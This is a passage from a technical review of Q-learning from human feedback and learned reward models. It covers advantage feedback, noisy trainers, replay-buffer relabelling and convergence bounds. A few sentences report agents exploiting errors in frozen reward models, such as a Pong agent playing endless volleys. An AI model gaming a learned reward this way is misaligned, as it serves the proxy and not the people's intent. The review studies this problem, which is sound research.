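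Knox and Stone also tried keeping γ high and removing the end of the episode. Suppose the corridor robot returns to A after reaching the kitchen and continues. Walking to the kitchen repeatedly then earns 1 at every step, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9, more than the 4.74 from pacing. With this change, their algorithm VI-TAMER became the first to learn successfully from human rewards while looking far ahead. But VI-TAMER updates every state in full sweeps. When Knox and Stone updated mainly the states near the agent, the positive bias caused problems even in endless tasks. Ordinary Q-learning updates the states the agent has just visited, so it probably has the same weakness.

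### Feedback that follows the agent's behaviour

Both TAMER and the signalling learner assume that feedback for a given action in a given state stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with online participants, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, and the experimenters examined the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

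The average feedback for the same step was 9.8 if the dog had been bad before, −18.3 if it had been passable and −10.8 if it had been good. Fatigue could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, but not why people reward a step in one group and punish the identical step in another. The experiment shows that people judge improvement, but it is weaker evidence of how finely they measure it, because the passable and good groups did not differ significantly.

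MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback approximates the advantage of an action:

A(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the agent's current policy, Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π, and V^π(s) is the value of following π from state s. An action has a positive advantage if it is better than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

As an example, a state has two actions, a good one worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and either ends the episode. If the agent chooses the good action with probability p, its behaviour is worth p on average, so the good action's advantage is 1 − p and the bad one's is −p. A trainer who gives the advantage as feedback gives 0.5 and −0.5 when p = 0.5, and 0.1 and −0.9 when p = 0.9. As the agent improves, praise for the good action shrinks and blame for the bad one grows by the same amount, so the gap between them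 is always 1.

If the trainer lets the praise fade in the same way but never scolds, the feedback is 1 − p for the good action and 0 for the bad one. The gap shrinks from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99. For a learner that treats these numbers as fixed values, the two actions become harder to tell apart, and a little noise can make it go back to the bad one. MacGlashan and colleagues report a case on a physical robot where TAMER unlearned a behaviour when the trainer gave diminishing praise.

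Their own method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), puts the feedback f directly into a policy-gradient update:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

The vector θ contains the policy's adjustable numbers, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction in which changing them makes action a more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, and blame makes it less likely. When the trainer is silent, f = 0 and the policy doesn't change. People used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours from camera images. COACH has no Q-table, and its success doesn't carry over to Q-learning.

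In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied learning when the designer doesn't know whether a trainer's feedback will be the immediate reward, a 1 or 0 depending on whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy, or the advantage. The original COACH algorithm ignores the discount factor γ, so it can settle on the wrong policy with either of the first two kinds of feedback. In one of their examples, going left is best when γ is above 0.6, and going right is best when it is below. Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ^t, where t is the number of steps since the episode began. They proved that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point.

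For Q-learning, their answers differ by type of feedback:

- Immediate rewards are what Q-learning expects, so the usual convergence theorem applies.
- With a 1 or 0 for matching the intended policy, Q-learning converges to that policy. An agent that always matches earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, and each mismatch removes a term.
- With advantage feedback, Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

The second result holds only for tasks in which the 1s continue. The corridor owner gave a 1 for each correct step and a 0 for each wrong one, but because the episode ended on arrival, pacing earned more reward than arriving. The proof for E-COACH uses the same sum and has the same limitation.

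Advantage feedback is difficult because the agent's table mixes judgements from different stages of training. Suppose one state offers three actions worth 0, 1 and 2. While the agent almost always picks the worst, the trainer gives the middle one about +1. Once the agent switches to the best action, the trainer gives that action about 0 and would give the middle one about −1. But if the agent hasn't tried the middle action lately, its table still lists that action at +1, so the agent goes back to it. This changes the agent's usual behaviour, and therefore the trainer's feedback for every action.

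The difficulty would disappear if the agent's policy stayed fixed. On average, the advantage equals the true reward plus γV^π(s′) − V^π(s). When these extra terms are summed along any path with the usual discounting, they cancel except for the value of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does next. Q-learning on feedback about a fixed policy would therefore find the right actions. Shah and colleagues suspect that carefully reducing the step size could keep learning stable even as the policy changes. Q-learning appeared to converge in their experiment, but they ran it only ten times, on a single 10-by-10 grid.

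The question still seems to be open. Later proofs also concern policy gradients. For example, *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) estimates advantages from human comparisons and proves convergence to a global optimum in infinite-horizon discounted tasks.

### When comparisons measure advantage

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip, which Knox and colleagues doubt. They show two clips, each two steps long, from a task with a reward of −1 per step. Both clips total −2, so the model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. But in one clip the agent takes the best route, and in the other it makes moves that will lower its long-run total by 4. Most viewers would presumably prefer the first.

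Their alternative keeps the formula but replaces each step's reward with the optimal advantage of the action taken, which is Q⋆(s, a) minus the value of the best action in s. This is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. The sums for the two clips become 0 and −4, and the predicted preference for the better clip rises to 98%. In earlier work, several of the same researchers found that this version fits real human answers better and needs fewer of them.

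If they are right, many reward models contain advantages rather than rewards. Using these as rewards in Q-learning is less harmful than it sounds. In the household example, going to the kitchen and washing each have an advantage of 0, and sweeping has 5 − 9 = −4. If the robot treats these as rewards, the best future from any state is worth 0, so the Q-values equal the advantages and the robot still goes to the kitchen. The discount factor no longer matters, and the robot doesn't need to look ahead. In 100 simulated environments, Q-learning learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 comparisons than from the true reward.

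Problems arise when the best action's estimated advantage isn't exactly 0. In an undiscounted task, if the estimates around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, the agent can gain by repeating the loop forever. If every loop totals less than 0, the agent will try to end the episode by any means. Knox and colleagues compared this approach with simply taking the action with the highest estimated advantage. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better. Including clips that run past the end of an episode brought the estimates closer to 0 but did not remove the error.

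Taking the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem, since adding a constant doesn't change which action is highest. But this method doesn't look ahead, and if people do compare total rewards, the robot will sweep the hall again. Knox and colleagues tested only small grid worlds with simulated preferences, so we don't know how often loops cause trouble in larger tasks.

They also use the idea to explain why developers can fine-tune chatbots with policy gradients one reply at a time, even though a conversation has many turns. Ignoring the later turns is correct if the learned numbers are advantages, but hard to justify if they are rewards.

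### Trainers who make mistakes

So far, the trainers have been sincere and accurate. Suppose instead that an action deserves either 1 or 0, and that the owner mistakenly gives 0 for a good action 20% of the time and 1 for a bad action 10% of the time. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, correct for this by replacing each observed reward with a surrogate whose average is the true reward. If e₊ is the error rate for good actions and e₋ the rate for bad ones, the replacements are:

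- for an observed 1: (1 − e₋) ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋), here 0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29;
- for an observed 0: −e₋ ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋), here −0.1 ÷ 0.7 = −0.14.

A good action now averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a bad one averages 0. With more than two reward levels, the correction uses the inverse of a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of observing each level for each true level. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning with these surrogate rewards converges to the true Q-values.

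This also adds noise, so the paper's bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − e₊ − e₋)². That factor is about 2 in this example and 25 if the two error rates add up to 0.8. If they add up to 1, the feedback carries no information and the formula is undefined.

With two reward levels, the uncorrected feedback averages 0.8 for good actions and 0.1 for bad ones, which is the true reward times 0.7 plus 0.1. In an endless task, plain Q-learning would eventually find the same policy from this feedback as from the true reward. The correction matters when episodes can end, because it removes the added constant, and when there are more reward levels, because errors in the feedback can then change the order of their averages.

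The method also requires the error rates. Wang and colleagues can estimate them from repeated observations, but only if the true reward for each state and action is fixed. In *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) avoid needing the rates. They take each observed reward and subtract another drawn at random from elsewhere in the task, and they proved that Q-learning then converges to the best policy. But the result is again, on average, the true reward multiplied by a positive number plus an unknown constant, so the problem from the table above returns when episodes can end.

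Both methods assume that the trainer is equally error-prone everywhere, but people are more likely to confuse actions that are similarly good. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) models this with a bell curve. The trainer is most likely to praise their favourite action. As actions get further from it, praise becomes less likely and criticism more likely, and the remaining probability is that the trainer gives no feedback. The algorithm estimates the favourite action and the width of the curve together.

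Forty students used the algorithm to set the brightness of a lamp for reading, watching videos and talking. It needed 6.0 steps per situation on average, compared with 8.2 for an older method that assumes people praise only the best action. Students who set the brightness themselves took 7.9, partly because they overshot from too bright to very dark. The result is encouraging, but brightness levels lie on a line, whereas there is no obvious distance between washing dishes and sweeping a hall. The lamp task also requires no planning ahead, so the algorithm learns a preferred action for each situation, not a reward that Q-learning could use elsewhere.

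A trainer's silence can be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe trainers who reward good actions and ignore bad ones, and others who punish bad actions and ignore good ones, so silence can mean "wrong" from one person and "fine" from another. In one study, researchers changed what silence meant just by changing the trainers' instructions. Telling trainers what their silence will mean may be easier than inferring it afterwards. Some assumption about errors in the feedback is unavoidable, because any agent can be misled if nothing is known about how its rewards are corrupted, according to a proof by Everitt and colleagues that Wang, Liu and Li cite.

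### How certain the estimate is

With only a few candidate rewards, the agent can maintain an exact posterior over them. How much each of the trainer's answers changes that posterior depends on how reliable the designer assumes the trainer is.

Suppose the dishes are worth 10 or 0 with equal probability, the counter is worth 4, and the owner prefers a clip of washing to a clip of wiping. The Bradley-Terry formula gives this answer a probability of 0.998 if the dishes are worth 10 and 0.018 if they are worth 0, so the robot becomes 98% sure that the dishes are worth 10. But this assumes the owner is almost infallible. If the designer divides all the rewards by 4 before applying the formula, which assumes a less consistent owner, the two probabilities become 0.82 and 0.27, and the same answer makes the robot only 75% sure.

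Reward networks have too many possible parameter settings to compute an exact posterior. A common substitute is an ensemble of several networks, each trained to predict the same kind of feedback. The estimate is uncertain where the networks disagree, and Christiano and colleagues used this disagreement to decide which clips to show people. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimate is correct, because the networks can all make the same mistake if their training assumes that people add up rewards when they actually judge advantages.

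A confidence interval has a more precise meaning, since a 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, derive such intervals for rewards learned from comparisons. They multiply the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a reliability score for each annotator, which depends on characteristics such as background. An annotator with a score of 0 guesses, and one with a negative score tends to prefer the worse answer. They estimate the rewards and reliability scores together, and the intervals widen to reflect the uncertainty in both.

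In simulations, the 95% intervals for the model's weights contained the true value 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons, 94.8% with 400 and 95.2% with 600. The intervals were very well calibrated, but they were wide. The true weights lay between 0.25 and 0.5, and the average interval was 1.26 long after 600 comparisons, so a typical interval could not establish whether a weight was positive. The simulated annotators followed the fitted model exactly, and the reward was a weighted sum of known features. Neither condition is guaranteed with real people and a reward network that is still learning its features.

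## Updating Q-values when the reward estimate changes

When new feedback changes the reward estimate, the Q-values still reflect the old estimate, and the agent keeps using them to calculate its targets. If the replay buffer stores a reward with each experience, those rewards are also out of date.

Some theoretical work doesn't cover reward estimates that change during training. *IncentRL* (2026), for example, defines a Q-learning target that includes a learned penalty, but its analysis treats the penalty as fixed.

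### How long an old reward lasts in a Q-value

Take a state with a single action that leads straight back to the same state. The action earns 1 each time and γ is 0.9, so its Q-value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. New feedback then revises the reward to 0. The correct Q-value is now 0, but the next target is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it still contains the old estimate. With a constant step size of 0.1, the update is

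Q ← Q + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9Q − Q) = 0.99Q

Each update removes only 1% of the Q-value, so the value takes about 69 updates to fall from 10 to 5 and about 230 to fall to 1. If the agent could also leave the state for a reward of 5, it would keep looping for about 69 updates, until its estimate for looping fell below 5.

Bootstrapping causes most of the delay. If the action ended the episode, the target would be 0 and each update would remove 10% of the Q-value (α = 0.1), halving it in 7 updates. In the loop, each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ), so correction takes longer when γ is higher. At γ = 0.99, halving the error takes 693 updates.

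Shrinking step sizes are far worse. Suppose the agent uses a step of 1/n on its nth visit and the revision comes after visit N. By visit M, the remaining fraction of the old value is roughly

(N ÷ M)^(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this reaches one half when M is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times N. If the revision came after 100 visits, the Q-value would halve at about visit 102,400. The convergence theorem also allows steps that shrink more slowly, such as 1/n^0.6. With these steps, the Q-value would halve about 500 visits after a revision at visit 1,000, compared with about a million visits for 1/n. A constant step responds even faster to late revisions, but noise in the rewards never averages out completely.

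### Rewards stored in the buffer

The calculation above assumes every update uses the new reward, but an agent with a replay buffer may still be sampling the old one. Suppose a buffer of a million experiences is full when the reward is revised, and each new experience replaces the oldest. After 500,000 more steps, half the stored rewards for the loop are still 1. Their average is 0.5, so replay moves the Q-value towards 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, however many updates the agent makes.

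The policy-gradient methods that Christiano and colleagues chose avoid this problem because they learn from recent experience and then discard it. This is wasteful because the agent has to gather new experience for every round of learning. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues kept the buffer but left out the rewards, storing what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw next. Whenever the agent sampled a batch of 32 experiences to train its deep Q-network, the current reward model calculated their rewards.

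This didn't completely remove the old reward's influence. The agent sampled experiences more often if their last target had been far from the Q-network's estimate, and it recalculated that priority only when it sampled the experience again. If an experience's target had been close to the estimate under the old reward, a long time could therefore pass before the agent sampled it again and used the new reward.

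Even so, deep Q-learning can work with a changing reward. Ibarz and colleagues compared their Q-learning agent, trained without demonstrations, with the earlier policy-gradient agent on six games. The Q-learner scored higher on Breakout (100 against 20) and Enduro (1,600 against 0), about the same on Pong, slightly lower on Seaquest, and much lower on Beamrider (3,000 against 10,000) and Qbert (5,800 against 13,000). It was trained on 6,800 labels and the other agent on 5,500, and the two projects differed in other ways, so the scores don't show which method is better.

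### Relabelling step by step

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, store the rewards and overwrite them. Their method runs as follows:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any feedback, earning a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. All of this experience goes into the buffer.
2. A teacher compares pairs of clips, and the reward model trains on the answers.
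3. The new reward model recalculates the reward of every experience in the buffer, including those from the exploration phase.
4. The agent continues to act. It stores each new experience with the current reward and trains on random batches from the whole buffer.
5. After a set number of steps, the method returns to step 2.

Relabelling lets the agent reuse experience that it gathered for another purpose. It also helps when a revision makes an action attractive that the agent had stopped taking. The buffer may already hold examples of that action, and their new rewards can raise its Q-value before the agent tries it again.

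To measure relabelling's contribution, Lee and colleagues used 1,400 comparisons to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk, running each version of the method ten times. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding the exploration phase improved it further. This is good evidence for relabelling, but it comes from one task with a simulated teacher. PEBBLE also uses soft actor-critic, which calculates its targets from a separate policy's actions, whereas Q-learning uses the maximum over all actions. Stored rewards enter the targets in the same way in both methods, so the benefit should carry over to Q-learning.

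Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained an ordinary deep Q-network to control the lights at a simulated four-way junction. A language model, not a person, compared stretches of traffic according to written instructions, such as reducing emissions with little or no loss of throughput. Every 5,000 steps, they trained the reward model on new comparisons and used it to relabel everything in the buffer.

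For the first 20,000 steps, this agent learned more slowly than agents with fixed rewards. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the changing reward slowed it, but they didn't test this separately. After 40,000 steps it did better than agents trained on throughput or emissions alone. It came close to an agent trained on a hand-weighted mix of the two, emitting about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second compared with 60. Finding that mix had taken a search over nine weightings. Each run used about 20,000 labels, which cost only 10 to 20 cents, far less than the same number of human judgements would. The language model was unsure about 44% of the pairs, and those went unused.

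### What relabelling costs

*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) says PEBBLE's main limitation is the large amount of computation needed for relabelling. Whether that amount is large depends on the method it is compared with. Relabelling the whole buffer takes one reward calculation per stored experience at each revision. Calculating rewards on demand takes one per sampled experience, no matter how often the agent samples it.

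For the Atari agent, calculating rewards on demand and relabelling the buffer take about the same amount of computation. The agent sampled 32 experiences every 4 steps and kept each reward model for 100,000 steps, which makes at least 800,000 calculations on demand, compared with a million for relabelling its full buffer. PEBBLE used batches of 1,024 on its walking tasks and revised the reward every 20,000 steps. At one batch per step, calculating on demand would take about 20 million calculations between revisions, while relabelling a buffer of 200,000 experiences takes 200,000. Relabelling therefore adds little to the computation needed to train a Q-network on the same 20 million samples.

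Recalculating rewards takes more computation when the reward model is larger or has more input to process. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) builds on PEBBLE, but its reward for each step depends on a window of recent steps, so each recalculation has to process the whole window.

Some wrong rewards in a buffer are not worth correcting. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) start with 50,000 experiences from random behaviour and give them all the lowest possible reward. They acknowledge that this biases both the reward model and the Q-values, but they found the bias to be small because random behaviour earns very little in these tasks. Adding this step to PEBBLE and three later methods significantly improved learning in 23 of 36 experiments and significantly harmed it in none.

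### What relabelling leaves behind

Relabelling corrects the stored rewards but not the bootstrapped part of the target. If the agent relabels the reward in every stored experience of the looping state from 1 to 0, the first target is still 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the Q-value still falls by only 1% per update. However, the agent can make these updates from stored experience, so the correction takes computing time but no further visits to the state.

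Most deep Q-learning systems add another delay by using a target network, an older copy of the Q-network that supplies the values in the targets. It steadies training by keeping the targets from moving with every update to the Q-network, but it also preserves values learned from the old reward. Even if the Q-network fits its targets perfectly between copies, the looping state's Q-value falls by only 10% from one copy to the next, so halving it takes 7 copies.

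Ibarz and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and copied the network every 8,000 steps. With ordinary one-step targets, the value of a looping state would take 69 copies, or 552,000 steps, to halve. They also used three-step targets, which add up three rewards before bootstrapping and multiply the old value by γ³. With three-step targets alone, halving would take 23 copies, or 184,000 steps. The reward model changed every 100,000 steps, which is too soon for the value to halve in either case.

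PEBBLE instead blends the networks gradually, moving the target network 0.5% of the way towards the Q-network at every second update. At γ = 0.99, the value left over from the old reward would take nearly 28,000 updates to halve, even if the Q-network fitted its targets instantly. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) still uses the same 0.5% rate. A higher rate would remove the old reward's influence sooner, but could make training less stable.

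The methods work despite these apparently severe delays for three reasons. First, the loop is a bad case because the action leads only back to the same wrong value. Second, action choice depends only on the differences between Q-values. If a revision lowers every reward by the same amount in an endless task, all the Q-values are too high for a while, but by roughly similar amounts, so the action with the highest Q-value may not change. Third, later revisions are probably smaller, because each new batch of labels adds less to what the reward model has already learned.

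One experiment suggests that outdated Q-values did little lasting harm on Atari. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents from scratch. Although these agents had no outdated values to unlearn, they didn't do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents whose reward had kept changing. However, some of the new agents learned to exploit errors in the frozen reward, which could have hidden a benefit of starting without outdated values.

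### How often to revise the reward

Frequent revisions give the Q-values less time to settle. In the looping state with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, 82% of the old error remains after 20 updates and less than 1% after 500. With γ = 0.99, 61% remains after 500 updates. This suggests that a designer should wait longer between revisions when γ is higher.

Infrequent revisions cause a different problem. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged, where the reward model's estimates are guesses. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repetitive volleys. With the frozen rewards on Atari, agents in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye similarly found behaviour that earned a high predicted reward but lowered the real score. When the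 reward model kept learning, annotators could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common.

Projects have settled on very different intervals:

| Project | Learning method | Steps between revisions | How old rewards are handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Policy gradient | Continuous revision | Little old experience to correct |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Deep Q-network | 100,000 | Calculation for each sampled batch |
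| Lee and colleagues | Soft actor-critic | 20,000 for walking and running; 2,400 or 4,800 for manipulation | Relabelling of the whole buffer |
| Zhao and colleagues | Deep Q-network | 5,000 | Relabelling of the whole buffer |

None of these experiments varied only the interval, so the table shows which intervals have worked, but not which is best. People's availability also limits the choice of interval. In the Atari project, human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent completed roughly 12 rounds of 100,000 steps in that time.

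Old feedback can also continue to affect the reward model. Christiano and colleagues trained theirs on only the last 3,000 labels, to give enough weight to judgements of the agent's current behaviour, while Ibarz and colleagues kept every label. Dropping old labels makes sense if people have changed their minds, but it discards useful evidence if they haven't.

Offline methods never revise the reward during Q-learning, so their stored rewards and Q-values don't go out of date. *PrefMoE* (2026) fits a reward model to a fixed set of human preferences, uses it to relabel a fixed set of experience once, and then trains with implicit Q-learning, a variant designed for fixed datasets. *OPRIDE* (2026) also relabels once, then lowers the discount factor where its value estimates vary most, so that errors in the learned reward inflate the Q-values less. However, the agent in these methods can't collect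 human judgements of its own new behaviour.

### Keeping or restarting the Q-network

A more drastic remedy is to discard the Q-network after a revision and train a new one on the relabelled buffer. This keeps all the experience but loses the computation that went into the old network. In the loop, a Q-value that restarts at 0 is already correct if the reward has fallen from 1 to 0. If the reward has only fallen to 0.9, the correct Q-value is 9. Keeping the old value then leaves an error of 1, while restarting creates an error of 9, which takes about 219 updates to shrink to 1.

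It is therefore better to restart the Q-network after large revisions, which tend to come early, and to keep it after small ones. PEBBLE's published algorithm keeps the policy and the buffer from the exploration phase but starts a new Q-network, because the old one was trained on a reward for novelty. It then keeps the new network through every revision.

A better starting reward also makes later revisions smaller. PrefO2O starts with a reward model trained on related tasks, each with 100 human comparisons. During training on the new task, it adjusts this model using labels that software infers from the old comparisons. This saves people's time on the new task but assumes that preferences carry over. In its experiments, transfer between different robots reduced performance by 5 to 15 percentage points.

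### Keeping the reward on one scale

Some revisions change every Q-value without changing which actions are best. Comparisons do not determine the scale of the reward, so a refitted model might double every reward. The Q-values would then have to double too, but they would do so faster in some states than in others, and the agent could choose badly in the meantime.

A shift in the average reward is just as disruptive. In an endless task with γ = 0.99, raising every reward by 0.05 raises every Q-value by 5. Ibarz and colleagues therefore rescaled the reward model every 100,000 steps so that its outputs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They chose 0.05 by experiment and found that training was very sensitive to it. PEBBLE limits each reward to between −1 and 1, which prevents extreme values but allows the scale to drift within those limits.

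*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes an extreme case outside Q-learning. Its agent chooses scientific experiments, and its rewards shrink about 500-fold over training because less is left to discover. A network that predicted value remained badly wrong even with frequent updates. ACE instead trains the policy directly on which experiment was better, since that ordering stayed the same. Rescaling would not help a Q-learner if the ordering changed.

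### Separating the reward from the dynamics

All these methods have to relearn Q-values because each Q-value mixes two kinds of information, what will happen and how much it is worth. Successor features store them separately. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features that the agent can observe:

R(s, a) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, a)

Here φᵢ(s, a) is the amount of feature i that the action produces, and wᵢ is what one unit of it is worth. For a given policy, the successor feature ψᵢ(s, a) is the expected discounted total of feature i after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The agent can learn it with the same kind of update as a Q-value, using φᵢ in place of the reward. The value of the action under that policy is then

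Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)

When feedback changes the weights, the agent recalculates this sum and has no old values to unlearn.

The household robot from the first section has two reward features: washed dishes, worth 10, and a swept hall, worth 5. Going to the kitchen leads to clean dishes one step later, so that action has successor features of 0.9 for dishes and 0 for the hall, and a value of 9. When the owner lowers the value of the dishes to 4, the robot multiplies 0.9 by 4, gets 3.6 and sweeps the hall straight away. With ordinary Q-learning and a small step size, the same switch took hundreds of trips to the kitchen.

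However, successor features describe what one policy will do. Suppose the robot can also wipe the kitchen counter, but its current policy always washes the dishes. The owner then says that the dishes are worth 0 and a clean counter is worth 8. Going to the kitchen and wiping would be worth 7.2, but the stored features for that trip still predict washing, so the robot values it at 0 and sweeps the hall for 5. It needs successor features for a policy that wipes. If it already has them from an earlier task, it can calculate the value of the trip under both policies and use the higher value.

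*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) traces the basic idea to Dayan in 1993 and its use for switching between tasks to Barreto and colleagues in 2017. That use assumes that the dynamics stay the same and the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If people care about something that no feature measures, changing the weights cannot add it to the reward.

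In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) learn the features from a fixed dataset without rewards. They represent a reward as a list of numbers z, and a network predicts the future features of a policy suited to z, which addresses the wiping-robot problem. Given human or simulated comparisons, the software can search for the z that best explains them without changing the network.

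Adjusting the network as well as running that search worked much better than the search alone. With 2,000 simulated comparisons per task, it raised average scores from 533 to 763 on four walking tasks, from 663 to 847 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, and from 69 to 571 on four navigation tasks. Fitting an ordinary reward model first and calculating z from it gave substantially lower scores than using the true reward. On the walking tasks, the adjustment took about an hour, on top of the initial training, to overtake the strongest competing method. Yang and colleagues fitted each task once to a fixed set of comparisons. An agent whose reward kept changing might have to repeat some of that adjustment after each revision.

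## When the Q-values converge and when they do not

Relabelling and extra updates help the Q-values catch up with a revised reward, but whether the Q-values converge depends on how the reward estimate behaves in the long run. The estimate may stop changing, keep moving within a narrow range, respond to the agent's behaviour, or drift indefinitely. The convergence guarantees get weaker in roughly that order.

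### A reward estimate that settles

Suppose the reward estimate for each state and action approaches a limit. If the agent stores its Q-values in a table and the other conditions of Watkins and Dayan's theorem hold, the Q-values converge to the optimal values for the limiting rewards, however many times the estimate was revised.

A proof has to deal with targets that contain Q-values which are themselves still changing. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, showed that it is enough to check a simpler algorithm. For Q-learning, the simpler algorithm uses the correct values in the bootstrapped part of the target:

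Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( rₜ(s, a) + γ max Q⋆(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

Here rₜ is the reward estimate at step t, and Q⋆ contains the optimal values for the limiting reward. Each table entry is now a running average of its targets. With the usual step sizes, the randomness in s′ averages out, the early reward estimates lose their weight, and the entry approaches Q⋆(s, a). The result also holds for the real algorithm because bootstrapping multiplies any error in the next state's value by γ, so new errors are smaller than the largest one already in the table.

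The revised reward may converge to something other than the true reward, just as a fixed reward model may differ from it. *RLAF* (2025) applies Watkins and Dayan's theorem to a learned reward, with an automaton instead of a person supplying the comparisons.

### A reward estimate that stays within a band

A reward estimate may never settle, for instance because new labels keep changing it slightly. Theorists then ask how far the Q-values can end up from those of a fixed base reward. *ε-MDPs* (Szita, Takács and Lörincz, 2002) showed that Q-learning can still find near-optimal policies when the environment's transition probabilities keep changing slightly. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) extended this to changing rewards. It required the changes to stay small only in the long run, so a finite number of large early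 revisions does no lasting harm.

Their Theorem 12 compares two fixed rewards, R₁ and R₂, in an otherwise identical environment. If the rewards differ by at most δ for every state and action, the optimal values differ by at most

δ ÷ (1 − γ)

They prove the same limit for Q-values. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.

Theorem 20 is about an agent that learns while the reward moves. It has three assumptions:

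- Given everything that has happened so far, the random noise in each target averages zero and has limited variance.
- The step sizes for each table entry meet the same condition as in Watkins and Dayan's theorem.
- Each update rule is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different tables brings them closer together by some factor β below 1. For Q-learning, β = γ.

Let ρ be the largest distance, in the long run, between the optimal values for the current reward and those for the base reward. The theorem guarantees that the learned values eventually stay within 4ρ ÷ (1 − β) of the base values. Here ρ is at most 1 and β is 0.9, so the bound is 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every Q-value lies between 0 and 10, so the learned and base values can differ by at most 10 and the bound of 40 adds no information.

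A direct argument does much better. Let e be the largest error in the table, measured from the optimal values for the base reward. In any target, the reward is wrong by at most δ and the bootstrapped part by at most γe, so the average target is wrong by at most δ + γe. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the table starts between 0 and 10, so that e is at most 10. The average target is then wrong by at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1. Since each entry is a running average of its targets, every error eventually falls to about 9.1 or less. The same reasoning then gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 9.1 = 8.29, and after n rounds the limit is

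1 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ

This approaches 1, or δ ÷ (1 − γ) in general, the same limit as for two fixed rewards. No smaller limit is possible, because in a task that never ends, a reward estimate that is 0.1 too high everywhere makes every Q-value exactly 1 too high.

The general theorem is much looser because it covers any sequence of contractions, including sequences that produce large oscillations. Csáji and Monostori give an example with two rules that each multiply the distance between any two points by 0.9, one with its fixed point at 1 and the other at −1. Starting from 0 and alternating the rules with a step size of 1 gives 1.9, −3.61 and 5.15. The sequence eventually swings between roughly 19 and −19 because each rule overshoots its own fixed point. Changing only the reward cannot cause this in Q-learning, because two updates that start from the same table with different rewards produce targets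 at most δ apart. The direct argument uses this fact, but the general theorem does not.

Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, found a limit of the same form for an agent that sets hotel prices. Cancellations and changes in the 1 to 14 days after booking account for 20–40% of revenue, so a fixed model of customer behaviour predicts that part of the reward in advance. They proved that the error of tabular Q-learning ends up proportional to the model's error divided by 1 − γ. A second error term comes from random sampling and shrinks with the square root of the number of steps. They also proved that the Q-values converge to the correct values if the model's error shrinks to zero.

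In a simulator based on 61,619 bookings, training a deep Q-network on predicted outcomes instead of waiting for the real ones made no detectable difference when conditions were stable. Using predictions significantly increased revenue in 5 of 10 scenarios where demand or competition shifted, by up to 12.4%. It lowered revenue by 1.4–2.6% when customers behaved in ways the model could not represent. The experiment involved no human judges, but it has the same structure as learning from a reward model. The losses came from the kind of error that more data of the same sort would not remove.

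### What the final policy loses

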